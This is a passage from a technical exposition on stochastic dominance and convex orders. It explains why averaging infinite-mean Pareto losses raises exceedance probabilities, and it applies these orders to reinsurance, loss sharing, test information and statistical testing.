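X ≤st θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ.

If at least two weights are positive, the average is strictly more likely to exceed every threshold above 1.

The equally weighted average of two losses exceeds x with probability 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²) when the index is 1, and with probability √(2x − 1)/x when the index is ½. The table also includes index 2, where the mean is finite.

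| Threshold | Index 2: one loss | Index 2: average | Index 1: one loss | Index 1: average | Index ½: one loss | Index ½: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 28.1% | 50% | 63.7% | 70.7% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.62% | 10% | 11.5% | 31.6% | 43.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | 1.03% | 10% | 14.1% |

With index 2, the comparison changes direction at a threshold between 2 and 10, much as it did at 50 for the losses of 0 or 100. With index 1 or ½, it never changes direction. At high thresholds, the two chances are nearly equal for index 1, while their ratio approaches √2 for index ½.

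The proof for index 1 is short. Take weights θ₁ and θ₂ and a threshold x above 1, and let δ = (x − θ₁)/θ₂. Since X₁ is at least 1, the average reaches x whenever X₂ reaches δ, which has probability 1/δ. If X₂ falls short of δ, it is still at least 1, so the average reaches x whenever X₁ reaches (x − θ₂)/θ₁. That has probability θ₁/(x − θ₂), which is more than θ₁/x. Hence

P(S ≥ x) > 1/δ + (1 − 1/δ)·θ₁/x = 1/x,

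where the last step uses θ₂δ = x − θ₁. At a threshold of 10 with equal weights, δ is 19, and these two cases already give 10.25%. The other 1.2 percentage points come from outcomes in which neither loss reaches 19 but the two together reach 20.

For more losses one repeats the argument, adding one loss at a time. For a smaller index, note that a Pareto loss with index α is Y^(1/α), where Y has index 1. The function f(y) = y^(1/α) is increasing and convex when α ≤ 1, so

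f(Y) ≤st f(θ₁Y₁ + … + θₙYₙ) ≤ θ₁f(Y₁) + … + θₙf(Yₙ).

The first step holds because increasing functions preserve dominance, and the second follows from convexity. The same two steps work for any loss that is an increasing convex function of Y, which Chen, Embrechts and Wang call super-Pareto. They also allow the losses to be negatively dependent, so that one large loss makes other large losses less likely. Negative dependence normally makes pooling more effective, but here pooling still does not reduce the risk.

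Two opposing effects explain the result. Pooling reduces each member's share of any one loss, but it also makes each member pay more often. For these losses, the second effect outweighs the first at every threshold. This remains true if each loss occurs only when a rare event happens, such as an earthquake, as long as the events are equally likely. It doesn't matter whether the events tend to coincide.

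*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces the failure of diversification to Fama's 1965 work on stable distributions, for which a sum of independent copies has the same shape as one copy. The average of n independent Cauchy risks has the same distribution as one of them, so diversification doesn't change the risk. For the Lévy distribution, a positive stable distribution with index ½, the average of n independent copies has the distribution of n times a single copy. Ibragimov proved in 2005 that for all positive stable losses with infinite mean, the average of independent copies first-order dominates a single copy.

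More recent work relaxes the assumptions. Chen, Hu and colleagues compare two diversified portfolios and show that the one with more even weights is larger, so an average of five such losses dominates an average of four. They also show that if positive losses follow the Pareto formula only beyond some level c, a more even portfolio with total weight 1 is still more likely to exceed any given threshold above c. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) extends the comparison to positively dependent losses that share a common shock. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, treat losses with different distributions and show that, outside trivial cases, the effect requires infinite means.

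### Who prefers the single loss

If the Pareto amounts are payoffs, everyone who prefers more to less should diversify, whether risk-averse or not. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest this as a reason venture capital firms, which are not obviously risk-averse, hold stakes in many start-ups. If the amounts are losses, everyone who prefers smaller losses should not diversify.

For losses, a risk-averse person with a concave utility function has an expected utility of minus infinity from either position, as Chen, Embrechts and Wang point out, so expected utility cannot distinguish them. Chen and Wang list models that can. One is value at risk, the quantile of the loss, which is always finite. At the 95% level it is 20 for a single loss with index 1 and about 21.7 for the average of two, but expected shortfall is infinite for both.

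A firm whose limited liability caps its loss at 100 is another case. Its expected loss is about 5.6 with one loss and 6.3 with the average of two. For people without such a limit, Chen and Wang also propose avoiding the infinities by comparing the two losses quantile by quantile and adding up the differences in disutility. For a risk-neutral person and index 1, the total is 0.69 in favour of the single loss.

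The same reasoning applies when firms trade risks. Chen and Wang describe a market in which each firm starts with its own independent loss and can trade parts of it for a price. If the losses have finite means and the firms use expected shortfall, each firm ends up with a share of every loss, in proportion to its initial exposure. If the losses are super-Pareto, the firms at most exchange whole positions instead of sharing losses.

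### Why finite means rule it out

If identically distributed losses have a finite mean, their weighted average has the same mean as a single loss. If either first-order dominated the other, the two would have the same distribution, as the section on first-order dominance showed. That happens only if the losses always equal one another.

To prove this, take the function φ(x) = √(1 + x²), which Chen, Hu and colleagues use in a similar argument. It is strictly convex, and it grows no faster than |x|, so its expectation is finite whenever the mean is. In every outcome,

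φ(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ) ≤ θ₁φ(X₁) + … + θₙφ(Xₙ).

If the average has the same distribution as one loss, both sides of the convexity inequality have the same expected value. They must then be equal with probability one, and because the function is strictly convex, this happens only when X₁ = … = Xₙ. The argument holds however the losses are related. Chen, Embrechts and Wang reach the same conclusion using expected shortfall.

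The first step fails when the means are infinite. The average of two losses with index 1 is more likely to exceed x than a single loss is, by ln(2x − 1)/(2x²), and the total area under this gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the means were finite, that area would be the difference between them and would have to be zero. Here both means are infinite, so the area doesn't have to be zero.

### The one-basket theorem

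The results so far hold for every choice of weights. Vincent's one-basket theorem can be checked for one choice at a time, and it covers independent, non-negative losses with different distributions. Take any loss Xᵢ, and any group that contains Xᵢ but leaves out at least one other loss. Let s be the total weight of the group. The theorem requires, for every such loss and group, that

s·P(Xᵢ > x) ≤ P(sXᵢ > x) for every x ≥ 0.

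The left side is the probability of a loss above x for someone who bears the whole loss with probability s and otherwise nothing. The right side is that probability for someone who bears a share s of the loss for certain. If the condition always holds, then R ≤st S, so taking on one randomly chosen risk in full gives a stochastically smaller loss than diversifying.

For two losses the proof takes a few lines. Write a and b for the chances that X₁ and X₂ exceed x. The average exceeds x in each of three separate cases:

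- both losses exceed x, with probability ab;
- X₁ alone exceeds x, and it exceeds x/θ₁, with probability at least θ₁a(1 − b);
- X₂ alone exceeds x, and it exceeds x/θ₂, with probability at least θ₂b(1 − a).

The bounds in the last two cases come from applying the condition with s = θ₁ and s = θ₂. Because the weights add up to 1, the three probabilities sum to θ₁a + θ₂b, which is the chance that R exceeds x.

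Vincent shows that a loss meets the condition for every share s exactly when x·P(X > x) never falls as x rises. For a Pareto loss this product is x^(1−α) beyond 1, so the index α must be at most 1. The condition forces an infinite mean, because once the product reaches a positive level c, P(X > x) stays at or above c/x, and the area under c/x is infinite. An infinite mean is not enough to meet the condition, though. A loss with P(X > x) = 1/(x ln x) beyond x = e has an infinite mean, but the product is 1/ln x, which keeps falling.

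The condition for one loss has a strange consequence for reinsurance. Suppose an insurer with a Pareto loss of index ½ passes half of it to a reinsurer. Each then has a 7.1% chance of bearing more than 100. If they instead toss a coin and the loser bears the whole loss, each has a 5% chance. At every threshold, the chance is lower with the coin than with equal shares, so both parties are better off with the coin.

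When losses come in whole units, dominance can depend on the weights. If Pareto losses with index 1 are rounded down to the nearest integer, an equally weighted average of any number of them dominates a single loss. Dominance fails with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, because the weighted average of two losses exceeds 1.9 with probability 61/132, about 46%, against 50% for one loss. The St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ, meets the condition only for shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. An equally weighted average of two lotteries therefore dominates one, but an equally weighted average of three does not. Chen, Hu and colleagues calculate that the average of three falls below 8 with probability 195/256, or 76.2%, against 75% for a single lottery.

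Vincent also explains why the theorem is less odd than it looks. At x = 0 the condition is s·P(X > 0) ≤ P(X > 0), which is true of every loss. Because distribution functions are right-continuous, the condition continues to hold on some interval above 0. So for any independent non-negative losses, diversification never lowers the chance of exceeding a small enough threshold. For the losses of 0 or 100 with equal weights, the condition holds for thresholds below 50 and fails from 50 to 100, and the comparison reversed at the same point. The one-basket theorem covers the losses for which the condition holds at every threshold.

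### What becomes of the convex order

The proof that S ≤cx R does not require finite means, so it also holds for Pareto losses with index 1. For these losses, the average is smaller than a single loss in the convex order but larger in first-order stochastic dominance. Both can be true because the convex order no longer measures spread when the means are infinite.

Part of the difficulty is that textbooks define the convex order in two ways, and Côté and Wang show how the two differ when means are not finite. The inclusive version requires E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(Y)] whenever φ is convex and both expectations are well-defined, even if infinite. The finite-only version requires it only when both expectations are finite.

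The finite-only and inclusive versions of the convex order give different results for a Pareto loss X with index 1 and its negative, −X. A convex function that rises anywhere has an infinite expectation under X, and one that falls anywhere has an infinite expectation under −X. The finite-only version can therefore compare X and −X only on constant functions, so each ranks below the other. Under the inclusive version neither ranks below the other, because max(x, 0) has an infinite expectation for X and an expectation of 0 for −X, and max(−x, 0) gives the reverse.

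Even the inclusive version gives strange results for Cauchy risks. Every nonconstant convex function grows at least linearly in at least one direction, so its expectation is infinite or undefined under a Cauchy risk and under its double. Each risk therefore ranks below the other under both definitions, although the double is more dispersed. Two risks with finite means can rank below each other only if they have the same distribution.

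Côté and Wang prefer the inclusive version because more of the theory survives. It remains transitive, while the finite-only version does not. The threshold test survives in a two-sided form, in which X ≤cx Y exactly when, for every w,

E[max(X − w, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − w, 0)] and E[max(w − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(w − Y, 0)].

The two inequalities together force the means to be equal when the means are finite, but without finite means both inequalities still have to be checked. A standard result about sums holds even without finite means. However X and Y depend on each other, X + Y is at most as large in the convex order as the sum of the same two risks when they rise and fall together, and at least as large as the sum when one always rises as the other falls. A risk that is larger in the convex order still has at least as high an expected shortfall, although that may be infinite.

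The two-sided test resolves the puzzle about diversification. For positive losses with infinite mean, the first inequality compares infinity with infinity, so it always holds. The convex ranking therefore depends only on the second inequality, which compares the expected shortfalls of the losses below each threshold. For index 1, the expected shortfall below 10 is about 6.7 for one loss and 6.2 for the average of two. The average has the smaller shortfall because it is larger in first-order dominance, so first-order dominance here implies the convex ranking.

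Côté and Wang suggest reading the convex order as a measure of deviation from the mean even when the mean is infinite. A loss that deviates more from an infinite mean is smaller, so deviation is no longer bad. They concede that preferences based on the convex order may then not capture what most people mean by risk, and that most people would want to respect first-order dominance first.

Without finite means, risks no longer have the shared mean that the convex order is built around. Chen and Wang cite an example by Puccetti and colleagues in which three standard Cauchy risks always sum to 0.66 under one form of dependence and to −0.66 under another. The same three distributions can therefore produce either a sure gain or a sure loss.

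### How heavy are real tails?

Whether any of this matters depends on whether actual losses have tail indices of 1 or less. Chen and Wang collect published estimates, including these:

| Losses | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Operational losses of banks, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Wind catastrophes | about 0.7 |
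| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | about 0.9 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |

Returns on ordinary financial assets are different. They typically have a finite mean, and only the fourth or fifth moment is infinite.

The index α is usually estimated with the Hill estimator, which uses the fact that when a loss with a Pareto tail exceeds a high level, the logarithm of its ratio to that level has mean 1/α. One averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest losses in the sample to the smallest among them, then takes the reciprocal of the average. For the Alberta wildfires, a cut-off near the top 5% of the data gives an average of about 1.18 and hence an index of 0.847.

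The method uses only a few observations, and the estimate depends on the chosen cut-off. Analysts look for a range of cut-offs over which the estimate is stable, but some data sets have none. For operational losses, Moscadelli's 2004 study of data from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found an index below 1 in six of the eight business lines, but it was significantly below 1 at the 95% level in only two. The earthquake range reaches well above 1, where diversification lowers the chance of very large losses. The nuclear and cyber estimates are the firmest of these because the whole reported range lies below 1.

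*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that infinite-mean models fit its own collection of examples better overall than finite-mean ones, but rightly concedes that nobody can be sure such a model generated any real data set. Chen and Wang accordingly advise against methods that rely on sample averages when an infinite mean cannot be ruled out. If the mean is infinite, the sample average grows without limit as the sample grows.

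### The objection that real losses are bounded

No loss of money can exceed all the money in the world, and most insurance contracts set a much lower limit. A bounded loss has a finite mean, so the average of several such losses cannot dominate a single one. On this view, the infinite-mean results do not apply to real losses.

Chen and Wang reply that infinite-mean models are justified because they fit the data, and that cutting off the tail gives answers that depend on the cutoff and can mislead. For example, a Pareto loss with index 1, capped at c, has mean 1 + ln c, which is 7.9 for a cap of a thousand, 14.8 for a million and 21.7 for a billion. With index ½ the means are about 62, 2,000 and 63,000. A planner who relies on the mean is therefore relying mostly on the cap, and the data seldom show where the cap lies.

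Comparisons at particular thresholds are less sensitive to a cap. If two losses with index 1 are each capped at 1,000, the cap doesn't affect whether their average exceeds a threshold below about 500, because a single loss at the cap is enough to carry the average past it. The average is therefore still more likely than a single loss to exceed any threshold from 1 to 500, but less likely to exceed higher thresholds below the cap. The two areas between the distribution functions are equal, at about 0.69 each, as equal means require. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove a general version for portfolios with total weight 1 in which every loss has some weight. The more even portfolio remains at least as likely to exceed each threshold up to the cap times the smallest weight in the less even one.

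The objection is correct about dominance, but the usual case for diversification still doesn't hold at the thresholds many firms care about. A firm that fails once its loss passes 100 is more likely to fail with the average of two capped losses than with one capped loss, even though the average has half the variance.

The effect of a cap also depends on the number of losses pooled. If n losses are each at least 1 and capped at c, a single loss at the cap brings their average to at least 1 + (c − 1)/n, and the cap begins to matter at that threshold. With a cap of 1,000, the threshold is about 500 for two losses but only about 2 for 1,000 losses, where the law of large numbers keeps the average close to its mean. The average of 1,000 independent losses with index 1, each capped at 1,000, has a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so it almost never exceeds 20. A single loss exceeds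 20 with probability 5%, and an average of two does so with probability 5.5%. An insurer that can pool only a few catastrophes, each large enough to ruin it, is therefore close to the infinite-mean case even though every loss is bounded, while one that can pool thousands is not.

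## Choosing the right comparison in practice

The choice between first-order dominance and the convex order often depends on whether something makes the two means equal. Competition, the terms of a contract or the rules of probability can do this. When the means are equal, first-order dominance can't rank two different distributions, but the convex order can still compare their spread. When nothing makes the means equal, the comparison has to start with size.

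### Waiting times

If the wait in one queue first-order dominates the wait in a second, every customer who dislikes waiting joins the second. As an earlier section described, competition between two shops can then equalise the average waits, so that only spread is left to compare. It can later equalise the variances too, after which neither order can rank the queues.

Denuit and colleagues define further orders for that last stage. The simplest ranks waits X and Y with the same mean and the same variance, and places X below Y when

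E[max(X − t, 0)²] ≤ E[max(Y − t, 0)²] for every t.

Suppose the wait in the first queue is 2 minutes with probability 20% and 12 minutes otherwise, while the wait in the second is 18 minutes with probability 20% and 8 minutes otherwise. Both waits have mean 10 and variance 16, but the first is below the second in the new order. At t = 8, for example, the expected squared excess of the wait over t is 12.8 for the first queue and 20 for the second. Anyone whose harm from waiting has a nonnegative third derivative prefers the first queue, where the unusual outcome is a short wait instead of a long one.

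### Reinsurance

An insurer can pass part of its total loss for the year, S, to a reinsurer. Jeng (2015), in *Stochastic Ordering of Reinsurance Structures*, first groups the usual contracts by expected loss cost, the average amount that the reinsurer pays. Within a group the means are equal, so the convex order applies. Suppose S is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the reinsurer pays 25 on average:

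| Contract | Reinsurer pays | Largest payment | Standard deviation of payment | Standard deviation of what the insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate limit | all of S, up to 29.3 | 29.3 | 8.1 | 23.5 |
| Quota share | half of S | 50 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Stop-loss | the part of S above 29.3 | 70.7 | 23.5 | 8.1 |

The first two payments are the amounts that a customer kept under a deductible and under half-and-half sharing in an earlier example, where the single-crossing rule showed that the capped amount is less spread out. The payments under the quota share and the stop-loss contract also cross once, so the stop-loss payment is the most spread out of the three. This ranking holds for any distribution of S. The ranking is reversed for what the insurer keeps after the reinsurer pays.

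Jeng uses the ranking to judge prices. An insurer expects losses of $35 million a year and has a 20% quota share, under which the reinsurer expects to pay $7 million and earns a margin of $1 million. The insurer considers switching to a stop-loss contract for losses above $40 million, with an expected payment of $3.5 million and a margin of $2 million. The convex order can compare this contract with a 10% quota share because both have an expected payment of $3.5 million. At the current quota share's rates, the 10% share would have a margin of only $0.5 million. The stop-loss contract's extra $1.5 million of margin pays the reinsurer for taking on more spread.

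First-order dominance ranks two contracts of the same type when their expected loss costs differ. For example, a 20% quota share pays at least as much as a 10% one whatever the loss. The dominant contract of the two also has the higher variance, because its extra payment never falls as the loss grows. Jeng says that first-order dominance implies a higher variance, but this is false in general, as an earlier section showed.

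The increasing convex order ranks some contracts of different types. The 10% quota share is below the stop-loss contract in the convex order, and lowering the stop-loss threshold gives a contract that is higher in the first-order sense, so the quota share is below all of these stop-loss contracts in the increasing convex order. But none of the three orders ranks the two contracts this insurer has to choose between, because the 20% quota share has the higher expected payment, while the stop-loss contract pays more once total losses pass $50 million.

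Some contracts pay part of each claim instead of part of the year's total. The distribution functions of their total payments can cross several times, so the single-crossing rule does not apply directly. Jeng ranks the payments per claim and extends the ranking to the totals, which is valid when the number of claims is independent of their sizes.

### Sharing a loss

Suppose several firms share a total loss S. A split assigns each firm a share, and the shares add up to S in every outcome. If the means are finite, any split can be replaced with another in which every share is an increasing function of S and no firm's share is more spread out than before. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints*, trace this theorem to Karl Borch's 1962 work on people who maximize expected utility. Michael Landsberger and Isaac Meilijson removed the restriction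 to expected utility in 1994.

Suppose two firms split a total payment that is equally likely to be 100 or 200. The first firm pays 80 when the total is 100 and 20 when it is 200, so the second pays 20 or 180. Now suppose the second firm takes over 30 of the first firm's payment when the total is 100, and the first takes over 30 of the second's when the total is 200. The first firm then pays 50 in both cases, and the second pays 50 or 150. Each firm's average payment is the same as before, but its payments are less spread out.

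Shares may also depend on something other than the total loss S. Suppose two firms have independent, identically distributed losses of 0 or 100, and each bears its own. When S is 100, one firm pays all of it and the other pays nothing. Replacing each share with its average given S makes both firms pay 50 in that case. These averages still add up to S, and Jensen's inequality, applied at each value of S, shows that they are less spread out than the original shares.

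So firms that dislike every mean-preserving spread need to consider only splits in which all shares rise together. Such splits also remove an incentive to cheat, since a firm that secretly inflates its own loss raises the total and so cannot lower its own share. The theorem does not determine which of these splits is best. If firm i minimises E[X] + δᵢ·Var(X), for instance, the best split gives each firm a fraction of S proportional to 1/δᵢ, apart from fixed payments between the firms.

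Regulators and contracts usually limit the possible splits. Blier-Wong and Lauzier prove that the theorem still holds if, whenever a split is allowed, so is every split in which no share is more spread out than before. Fixed caps meet this condition because making a share less spread out cannot raise its maximum. Ceilings on expected shortfall meet it because a less spread-out share never has a higher expected shortfall. With fixed caps, the firms in the last example share each further unit of loss in proportion to 1/δᵢ until one reaches its cap. The others then divide the rest in the same proportions.

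A deductible on each firm's own loss lacks this property. If two firms have independent losses of 0 or 100 and each must bear the first 100 of its own loss, each firm keeps its entire loss, so they cannot share losses equally.

A ceiling on value at risk is not consistent with the convex order either. Suppose the total loss is 2 with probability 0.5%, 4 with probability 0.25%, and otherwise 0, and neither firm's value at risk at the 99.5% level may exceed 1. If each firm's share must rise with the total, each has to pay 1 when the total is 2. Without that requirement, one firm can pay the whole 2 in half of those cases, split it equally in the other half, and pay the whole 4 in the worst case. It still meets the ceiling because it pays more than 1 with a probability of only 0.5%. If one firm minimises expected shortfall at the 99% level and the other at 99.25%, dropping the requirement lowers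 the sum of the two from 2.25 to about 2.08. The ceiling does not prevent one firm from bearing the entire worst loss, and Blier-Wong and Lauzier suggest a ceiling on expected shortfall instead.

### Information

A doctor thinks a patient has a disease with probability 0.5. One test would change this probability to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and another would change it to 0.1 or 0.9, also with equal probability.

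First-order dominance cannot help the doctor choose between these tests. The possible new beliefs must average to the old one, since otherwise the doctor should have changed the old belief before testing. Every test therefore gives the same mean belief, and first-order dominance can rank two distributions with the same mean only if they are identical. A higher belief is also not better than a lower one, because a belief of 0.1 is as useful to the doctor as a belief of 0.9.

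The convex order does rank the tests, since moving the second test's beliefs, 0.1 and 0.9, halfway toward 0.5 gives the first test's, 0.3 and 0.7. To see why more spread is an advantage here, suppose treatment is worth p − w when the belief is p, where w reflects side effects, and no treatment is worth 0. The doctor treats when p exceeds w, so the expected value is E[max(p − w, 0)], the stop-loss function of the belief at w. With w = 0.4, it is 0.1 without a test, 0.15 with the first test and 0.25 with the second. With more than two possible actions, the value of the best one is the maximum of several linear functions of p, which is also convex.

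David Blackwell proved in 1951 that the converse also holds. Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof for finitely many states. One test is therefore at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when its beliefs are larger in the convex order. This is equivalent to being able to reproduce the weaker test by adding noise to the results of the stronger one. For example, the test that leads to beliefs of 0.1 or 0.9 is right 90% of the time. Reversing its result at random a quarter of the time makes it right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, the accuracy of the other test.

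A better test may not improve a particular decision. In one of Liang's examples, a test that is right 75% of the time leads to a belief of 0.25 or 0.75, and two independent runs lead to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The second run spreads the beliefs out further, but someone who only has to guess the state will be right 75% of the time after one run or two.

The convex order cannot rank every pair of tests. Suppose a third test proves the disease with probability 0.2 and otherwise lowers the belief to 0.375. The variance of its beliefs is 0.0625, compared with 0.04 for the test that leads to 0.3 or 0.7. But if w is 0.35, the doctor treats whatever the result of the third test, so that test is useless, while the other test can change the decision by lowering the belief to 0.3. If w is 0.8, only the third test can change the decision.

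### Crops and treatments

A farmer choosing between crop varieties or a doctor choosing between treatments can't assume that the means are equal. First-order dominance is convincing where it holds, because it assumes only that people prefer more to less. But McCarl (1996), in *Stochastic Dominance Notes*, calls it "not terribly useful", because one variety has to do at least as well as the other at every level of probability. A variety that is much better in all but the worst season fails the test if its worst yield is slightly lower. Similarly, an operation with a higher risk of death in the first week than a drug cannot dominate the drug in survival time, however many years it adds later.

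Second-order dominance fails in these cases too, because the most cautious people care mainly about the worst outcome. If the two distribution functions cross only once, one can calculate the level of risk aversion at which people switch from one option to the other. For a normal payoff and constant absolute risk aversion r, the certainty equivalent is the mean minus r/2 times the variance. Suppose one crop earns $600 on average with a standard deviation of $150, and another earns $560 with a standard deviation of $100. The certainty equivalents are equal when r = 2 × 40 / (22,500 − 10,000) = 0.0064. Farmers with a higher r choose the second crop, and those with a lower r choose the first.

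McCarl also warns about short records, such as five years of yields for a crop that could face many kinds of weather. If two varieties have the same yield distribution and each is sampled over five independent seasons, there is still a one-in-three chance that one sample dominates the other at every threshold.

Farmers can also plant both crops. McCarl suggests treating each mixture, such as 95% corn and 5% cotton, as a separate alternative. Its distribution depends on how the two yields move together, so it cannot be worked out from the crops' separate distributions. Similarly, medical trials can show that survival times under a drug dominate those under a placebo, but not that every patient would live longer with the drug.

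### Testing an order on samples

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would be unlikely under it, and the most common null is that the order holds. For X ≤st Y, the natural statistic is the largest amount by which the sample distribution function of Y lies above that of X, multiplied by a factor that grows with the sample sizes. *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance* (Barrett and Donald, 2003) develops tests of this type for dominance of any order.

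Baringhaus and Grübel (2009), in *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order*, test whether X ≤icx Y by comparing sample stop-loss functions. One of their statistics is the largest excess of X's function over Y's, and the other is the total area of the excess. To find out how large an excess chance alone would produce, they use the bootstrap:

1. Pool the two samples, which represents the borderline case where both risks have the same distribution.
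2. Draw two artificial samples from the pool and calculate the statistic.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000, and find the value that only 5% of the results exceed.
4. Reject the null if the statistic from the real data exceeds that value.

In one example, where the first sample is three times as large as the second, giving every observation in the pool the same weight raises the rate of false rejections from 5% to nearly 10%. Baringhaus and Grübel avoid this by giving each sample the total weight that the other would normally have.

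Rank-based tests, such as the Wilcoxon test, do not work for the increasing convex order. They use only the order of the observations, and a strictly increasing transformation leaves that order unchanged but can change whether X ≤icx Y holds. Baringhaus and Grübel give a pair for which X ≤icx Y holds, but a random draw of X exceeds a random draw of Y about 55% of the time. With enough data from this pair, the Wilcoxon test almost certainly rejects the true ranking.

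Failing to reject a ranking proves little. Differences in spread are harder to detect than large differences in size. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y is uniform between ¼ and ¾. The means are equal and X is more spread out, so X ≤icx Y is false. With 50 observations of each, the two tests rejected it in only 34% and 38% of simulations. They rejected a false ranking in 99% and 93% of simulations when the supposedly smaller loss had twice the mean of the other.

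Davidson and Duclos therefore reverse the null hypothesis in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (2008). Rejecting the null that Y does not dominate X leaves only dominance. The test divides the gap between the sample distribution functions at each threshold by its standard error. Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed in 1994 to use the smallest of these ratios as the statistic, so the gap must be large relative to its standard error at every threshold. At the 5% level, the smallest ratio must exceed about 1.64.

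Continuous data can never support dominance over the whole range. Only one observation lies at or below the lowest value in the two samples. If it comes from a sample of size n, the gap between the two empirical distribution functions there is 1/n and its standard error is also about 1/n, so the gap is only about one standard error however large the samples are. Davidson and Duclos conclude that data can support dominance only over a limited range, such as the incomes around a poverty line. Such a result applies to people whose utility changes only within that range.

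Other tests have a null hypothesis that the two distributions are equal, with the increasing convex order as the only alternative. Rejecting equality then supports the order only if we already know that either equality or the order holds. Saha, Chakraborty and Anis (2026), in *Tests for Increasing Convex Ordering Based on Generalized Tsallis Entropy Measures*, compare a single number for each loss, which in one version is half the expected distance between two independent draws. They state that a loss that is larger in the increasing convex order always has the larger number, but this can be false when the means differ. For example, a loss that is uniform between 100 and 101 always exceeds one that is uniform between 0 and 100, yet their numbers are about 0.17 and 16.7. That version of the test measures spread, so it suits losses with equal means.

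The form of the data also affects the choice of test. Returns on two funds in the same months depend on each other and often on earlier months, and pooling them as separate observations would lose that dependence. Linton, Maasoumi and Whang (2003), in *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes*, allow for both kinds of dependence by recalculating the statistic on smaller parts of the data. For second-order dominance, Lando and Legramanti (2023), in *A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance*, report that the classic tests need bounded amounts and sometimes miss violations, and they propose tests based on Lorenz curves. For users who accept small violations, *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* compares an estimated violation ratio with a limit fixed in advance. It uses the bootstrap because the normal approximation is poor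 unless samples are very large.

### When are two means equal?

The convex order requires equal means, but two sample means almost never agree exactly. *Statistical inference of convex order by Wasserstein projection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that one therefore cannot test the order by replacing the true distributions with samples in its definition. Suppose the sample means differ by 0.01 although the true means are equal. The functions cx and −cx are convex for every c > 0, so one of them gives a violation of 0.01c, which grows without limit as c increases.

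Kim and colleagues instead measure how far the probability of X must be moved to obtain a risk below Y in the convex order. If the only obstacle is a difference of 0.01 in the means, that distance is 0.01. The test rejects the convex order when the distance is too large, and the distance also indicates how serious the violation is.

No test can establish that the means are equal, and samples of ordinary size miss differences that matter. Suppose we have 50 observations of a payoff with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and 50 of a payoff with mean 55 and standard deviation 30. The standard error of the difference in sample means is about 4.5, so a two-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five takes about 314 observations of each payoff, and detecting a difference of 1 as often takes about 7,850. As an earlier section explained,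 any excess in the second mean, however small, makes risk-averse people disagree about which payoff is better.

The best reason to treat two means as equal is knowing that the way the risks arise makes them equal, as with fair noise, beliefs after a test, or contracts set to the same expected cost. Without such knowledge, one can test the increasing convex order for losses or second-order dominance for payoffs, neither of which requires equal means. One can also subtract each sample's mean and compare spread alone, but the difference in size then has to be assessed separately.

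### A procedure

1. Check that the means are finite. If the amounts have no low limit and the tail index could be 1 or less, sample averages and sample stop-loss functions are unreliable, and it is safer to compare the chances of exceeding particular thresholds. If the question is whether to pool such losses, Lando and Oliveira (2026), in *Nonparametric tests for stochastic dominance between linear combinations of risks*, offer a test that needs no finite mean. Its null is that one weighted combination of independent losses dominates another, so failing to reject it is again not proof.
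2. Compare the means. Decide whether the way the risks arise makes them equal. If they differ, only the risk with the higher mean can be the larger one under first-order dominance or the increasing convex order.
3. Look for crossings of the distribution functions, and if there are any, compare the stop-loss functions as well. For payoffs with different means, compare the expected shortfalls below each threshold instead.
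4. Choose the order from the table, which assumes finite means.

| Means | What the functions show | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Distribution functions do not cross | First-order dominance |
| Equal | Distribution functions cross once, or stop-loss functions do not cross | Convex order |
| Different, amounts are losses | Distribution functions cross, but stop-loss functions do not | Increasing convex order |
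| Different, amounts are payoffs | Distribution functions cross, but expected shortfalls do not | Second-order dominance |

If the stop-loss functions or expected shortfalls also cross, some risk-averse people will prefer one risk and some will prefer the other. The choice then depends on a particular person's utility function, or on a limit to how cautious or bold the people concerned can be.
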